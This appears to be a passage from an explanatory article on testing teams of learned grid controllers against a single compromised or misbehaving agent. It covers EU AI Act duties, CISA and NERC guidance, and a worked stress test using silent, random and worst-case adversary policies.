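If each inverter independently has a q = 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 3.7% for 38 inverters and 63% for 1,000. Suppose a safety margin costs c = €10,000 a year and would prevent a loss of L = €1 million. By the rule c/(c + L), the margin is worth having once the yearly risk exceeds about 1%. The operator of the 38 inverters faces a 3.7% risk and should pay for the margin, even though any particular inverter is very unlikely to be compromised.

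The assumption of independence fails if an intruder takes over a cloud service that controls many inverters. Incidents would then be rarer than the formula predicts but much larger. A defence designed for one misbehaving agent might be of little use against them.

Because these attacks move faster than people can respond, the FBI advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically. On a grid, automatic isolation should cut a device's remote access without switching it off, in case the alarm is false.

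### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, testing and human oversight. One high-risk category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and electricity supply, among other services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The same regulation changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

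A team of inverters trained to reduce power losses could count as high-risk under the Act or not. In normal operation it only saves energy, but if one hijacked inverter could start a cascade of trips, the team's failure might well endanger people. An operator would have to test the team with a misbehaving agent to find out, although the Act requires testing only once the team counts as high-risk.

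The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of how to apply the category:

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision | No |
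| Optimising a communication network or predicting its load | No |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, since a person makes the decision in both. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but it leaves the forecast out of scope because it sees no direct link to harm. A tool that acted on such a forecast automatically would have a more direct link. Swissgrid's tool does this, though it is only a comparison because Switzerland is not in the EU. For communication networks, the draft would exclude most learned routing if the routing's only purpose is to use the network better.

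These duties have two more exceptions. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines cover a system only if the organisation using it is officially a "critical entity", so the same software could be classed as high-risk at a national grid operator and unregulated at a small company that manages rooftop batteries. Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator that retrains its agents every year would have to judge whether each new policy is a significant change.

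For systems that do count as high-risk, Article 15 of the Act requires resilience to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with other systems. These could well include faults caused by a misbehaving agent, but the article doesn't prescribe a test for one. The article also sets cybersecurity requirements, which a product can now meet by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Better security makes an intruder less likely to take over an inverter, but it doesn't show how the other 37 would respond if that happened.

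### Official guidance and grid standards

The most specific official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a voluntary guide that nine agencies from seven countries published jointly on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment.

CISA advises operators to test first on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside live service, and only then in production. The second stage can include hardware in the loop, where real devices are connected to a simulated grid. CISA also recommends setting thresholds that trigger a fallback to conventional or manual control, and planning for the new ways a system with AI can fail. Its guidance mentions that the risk of cascading failure is higher when automated actions become more closely linked. But the section on testing doesn't specify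 which failures to simulate, and it doesn't call for a test with one misbehaving agent.

CISA also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. This is sensible for slow decisions, such as planning tomorrow's switching, but would help much less in a cascade as fast as the Iberian blackout. CISA cautions that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so some protection has to work without a person.

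Grid reliability standards are closer to a concrete test. NERC, the body that sets them for North America, requires planners to simulate the loss of lines, transformers and generators. European rules for transmission grids also build on the N-1 criterion. NERC's planning standard mentions a successful cyberattack, but as one possible cause of losing two power stations. These simulations of lost equipment don't cover a plant that stays connected and misbehaves.

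NERC's cybersecurity standards cover, among other things, who can access important control systems and how operators recover them after an attack. They apply to the high-voltage grid, so they leave out rooftop inverters on local power networks, where engineers most often propose using cooperative agents.

### A test before deployment

An operator doesn't need to wait for a rule. The following test needs only the trained policies and a simulator that includes the grid's protective relays:

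1. Choose a range of operating conditions, such as a sunny noon and a winter evening, and a list of ordinary outages, such as the loss of one line.
2. Run every combination with all agents working, to establish what the outage does by itself.
3. Replace one agent with a silent policy, which sends no messages and leaves the device idle, and repeat the runs.
4. Replace the same agent with a random policy, which picks settings from the device's whole physical range and holds each for a while. Settings that change at every step would partly cancel out.
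5. Replace it with a worst-case policy, trained against the other agents to cause the most serious limit violations.
6. Do the same for every other agent.

The misbehaviour should last as long as staff would need to find and stop it, perhaps several hours. The agent then resumes its normal policy. In each run, the operator records how far and for how long any component exceeded its limits, what tripped and how many customers lost power. Recovery time runs from when the agent resumes its normal policy until every component is back within its limits and stays there.

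The example of the town with three power lines and a battery shows why the test needs both the three policies and the outage. Each line is rated at 100 MW, and together they carry 195 MW when the battery is idle. The battery can charge or discharge at up to 30 MW.

| Battery's policy | Each of three lines | Each of two lines after an outage | Overload after the outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 65 MW | 97.5 MW | No |
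| Random | 55 to 75 MW | 82.5 to 112.5 MW | For 42% of settings |
| Worst case | 75 MW | 112.5 MW | Yes |

The grid passes with all three policies when there is no outage, and it also passes with the outage if the battery is only silent. An operator who ran just one of these tests would conclude that the grid was safe.

Average reward could also hide the problem. Suppose a normal day scores 100 points, an overload subtracts 50, and one simulated day in a hundred includes an outage. Even if every outage led to an overload, the average would fall by only half a point. For the same reason, the adversary in step 5 should learn from limit violations rather than lost reward, which proved a poor guide to violations in Chung and Zhang's voltage tests.

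With 38 inverters, three policies, 20 outages and 50 operating conditions, the test takes a manageable 114,000 runs. If each run covers a day in three-minute steps and each step takes a hundredth of a second to compute, the whole set takes about 150 hours on one processor, or an hour and a half on 100. Training the 38 adversaries is extra and will probably take longer than the runs. An operator with thousands of devices could start with those whose position or size makes them most dangerous.

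Each inverter then has 1,000 runs with each policy. If the random policy causes no violations in its runs, and the runs are a fair sample of real conditions, the true violation rate is probably below 0.3% (3 divided by the number of runs, a standard rule for 95% confidence). No such limit applies to the worst-case policy, because a different adversary might find a weakness that the trained one missed. Training several adversaries for each agent reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

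The operator should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. The N-1 criterion doesn't require a grid to survive losing a line while a device misbehaves, so some violations may be unavoidable. The operator can identify these by running the same test with conventional controllers, such as droop control. The learned team is the problem if the grid overloads only under its control. If the grid also overloads under conventional control, it needs more capacity or tighter limits on the device.

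Two additions would cover risks that the basic test misses. The first replaces all devices from the same manufacturer at once, because an intruder could take over their shared cloud service. The second falsifies an agent's readings but leaves its policy unchanged.

The test also works for a communication network. A silent router stops forwarding packets, a random one splits traffic arbitrarily, and a worst-case one learns to make its neighbours' queues overflow. The ordinary outage is a broken link, and the results to record are lost packets and the time until the queues return to normal. The simulation must include senders that resend lost packets, because they can prolong the congestion after the router has recovered.

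A good result in simulation may not carry over to real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compared a learned controller with fixed rules on an industrial energy system. In 90 simulated days, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three days on the real system, it cost slightly more than the fixed rules, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. It also scored worse on security of supply, at 3.5 against 1.1, where lower is better. Three days are too few to settle which controller is better, but the simulator clearly overstated the learned controller's performance, even though the researchers had calibrated it to the real system.

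The operator should therefore repeat the most damaging runs with real inverters and relays connected to the simulated grid. The agents can then run alongside the existing controllers for some months, receiving live measurements but controlling no devices. This would show how often real conditions fall outside those tested, and the operator could add the missing conditions to the simulator and retest the team before giving it control.
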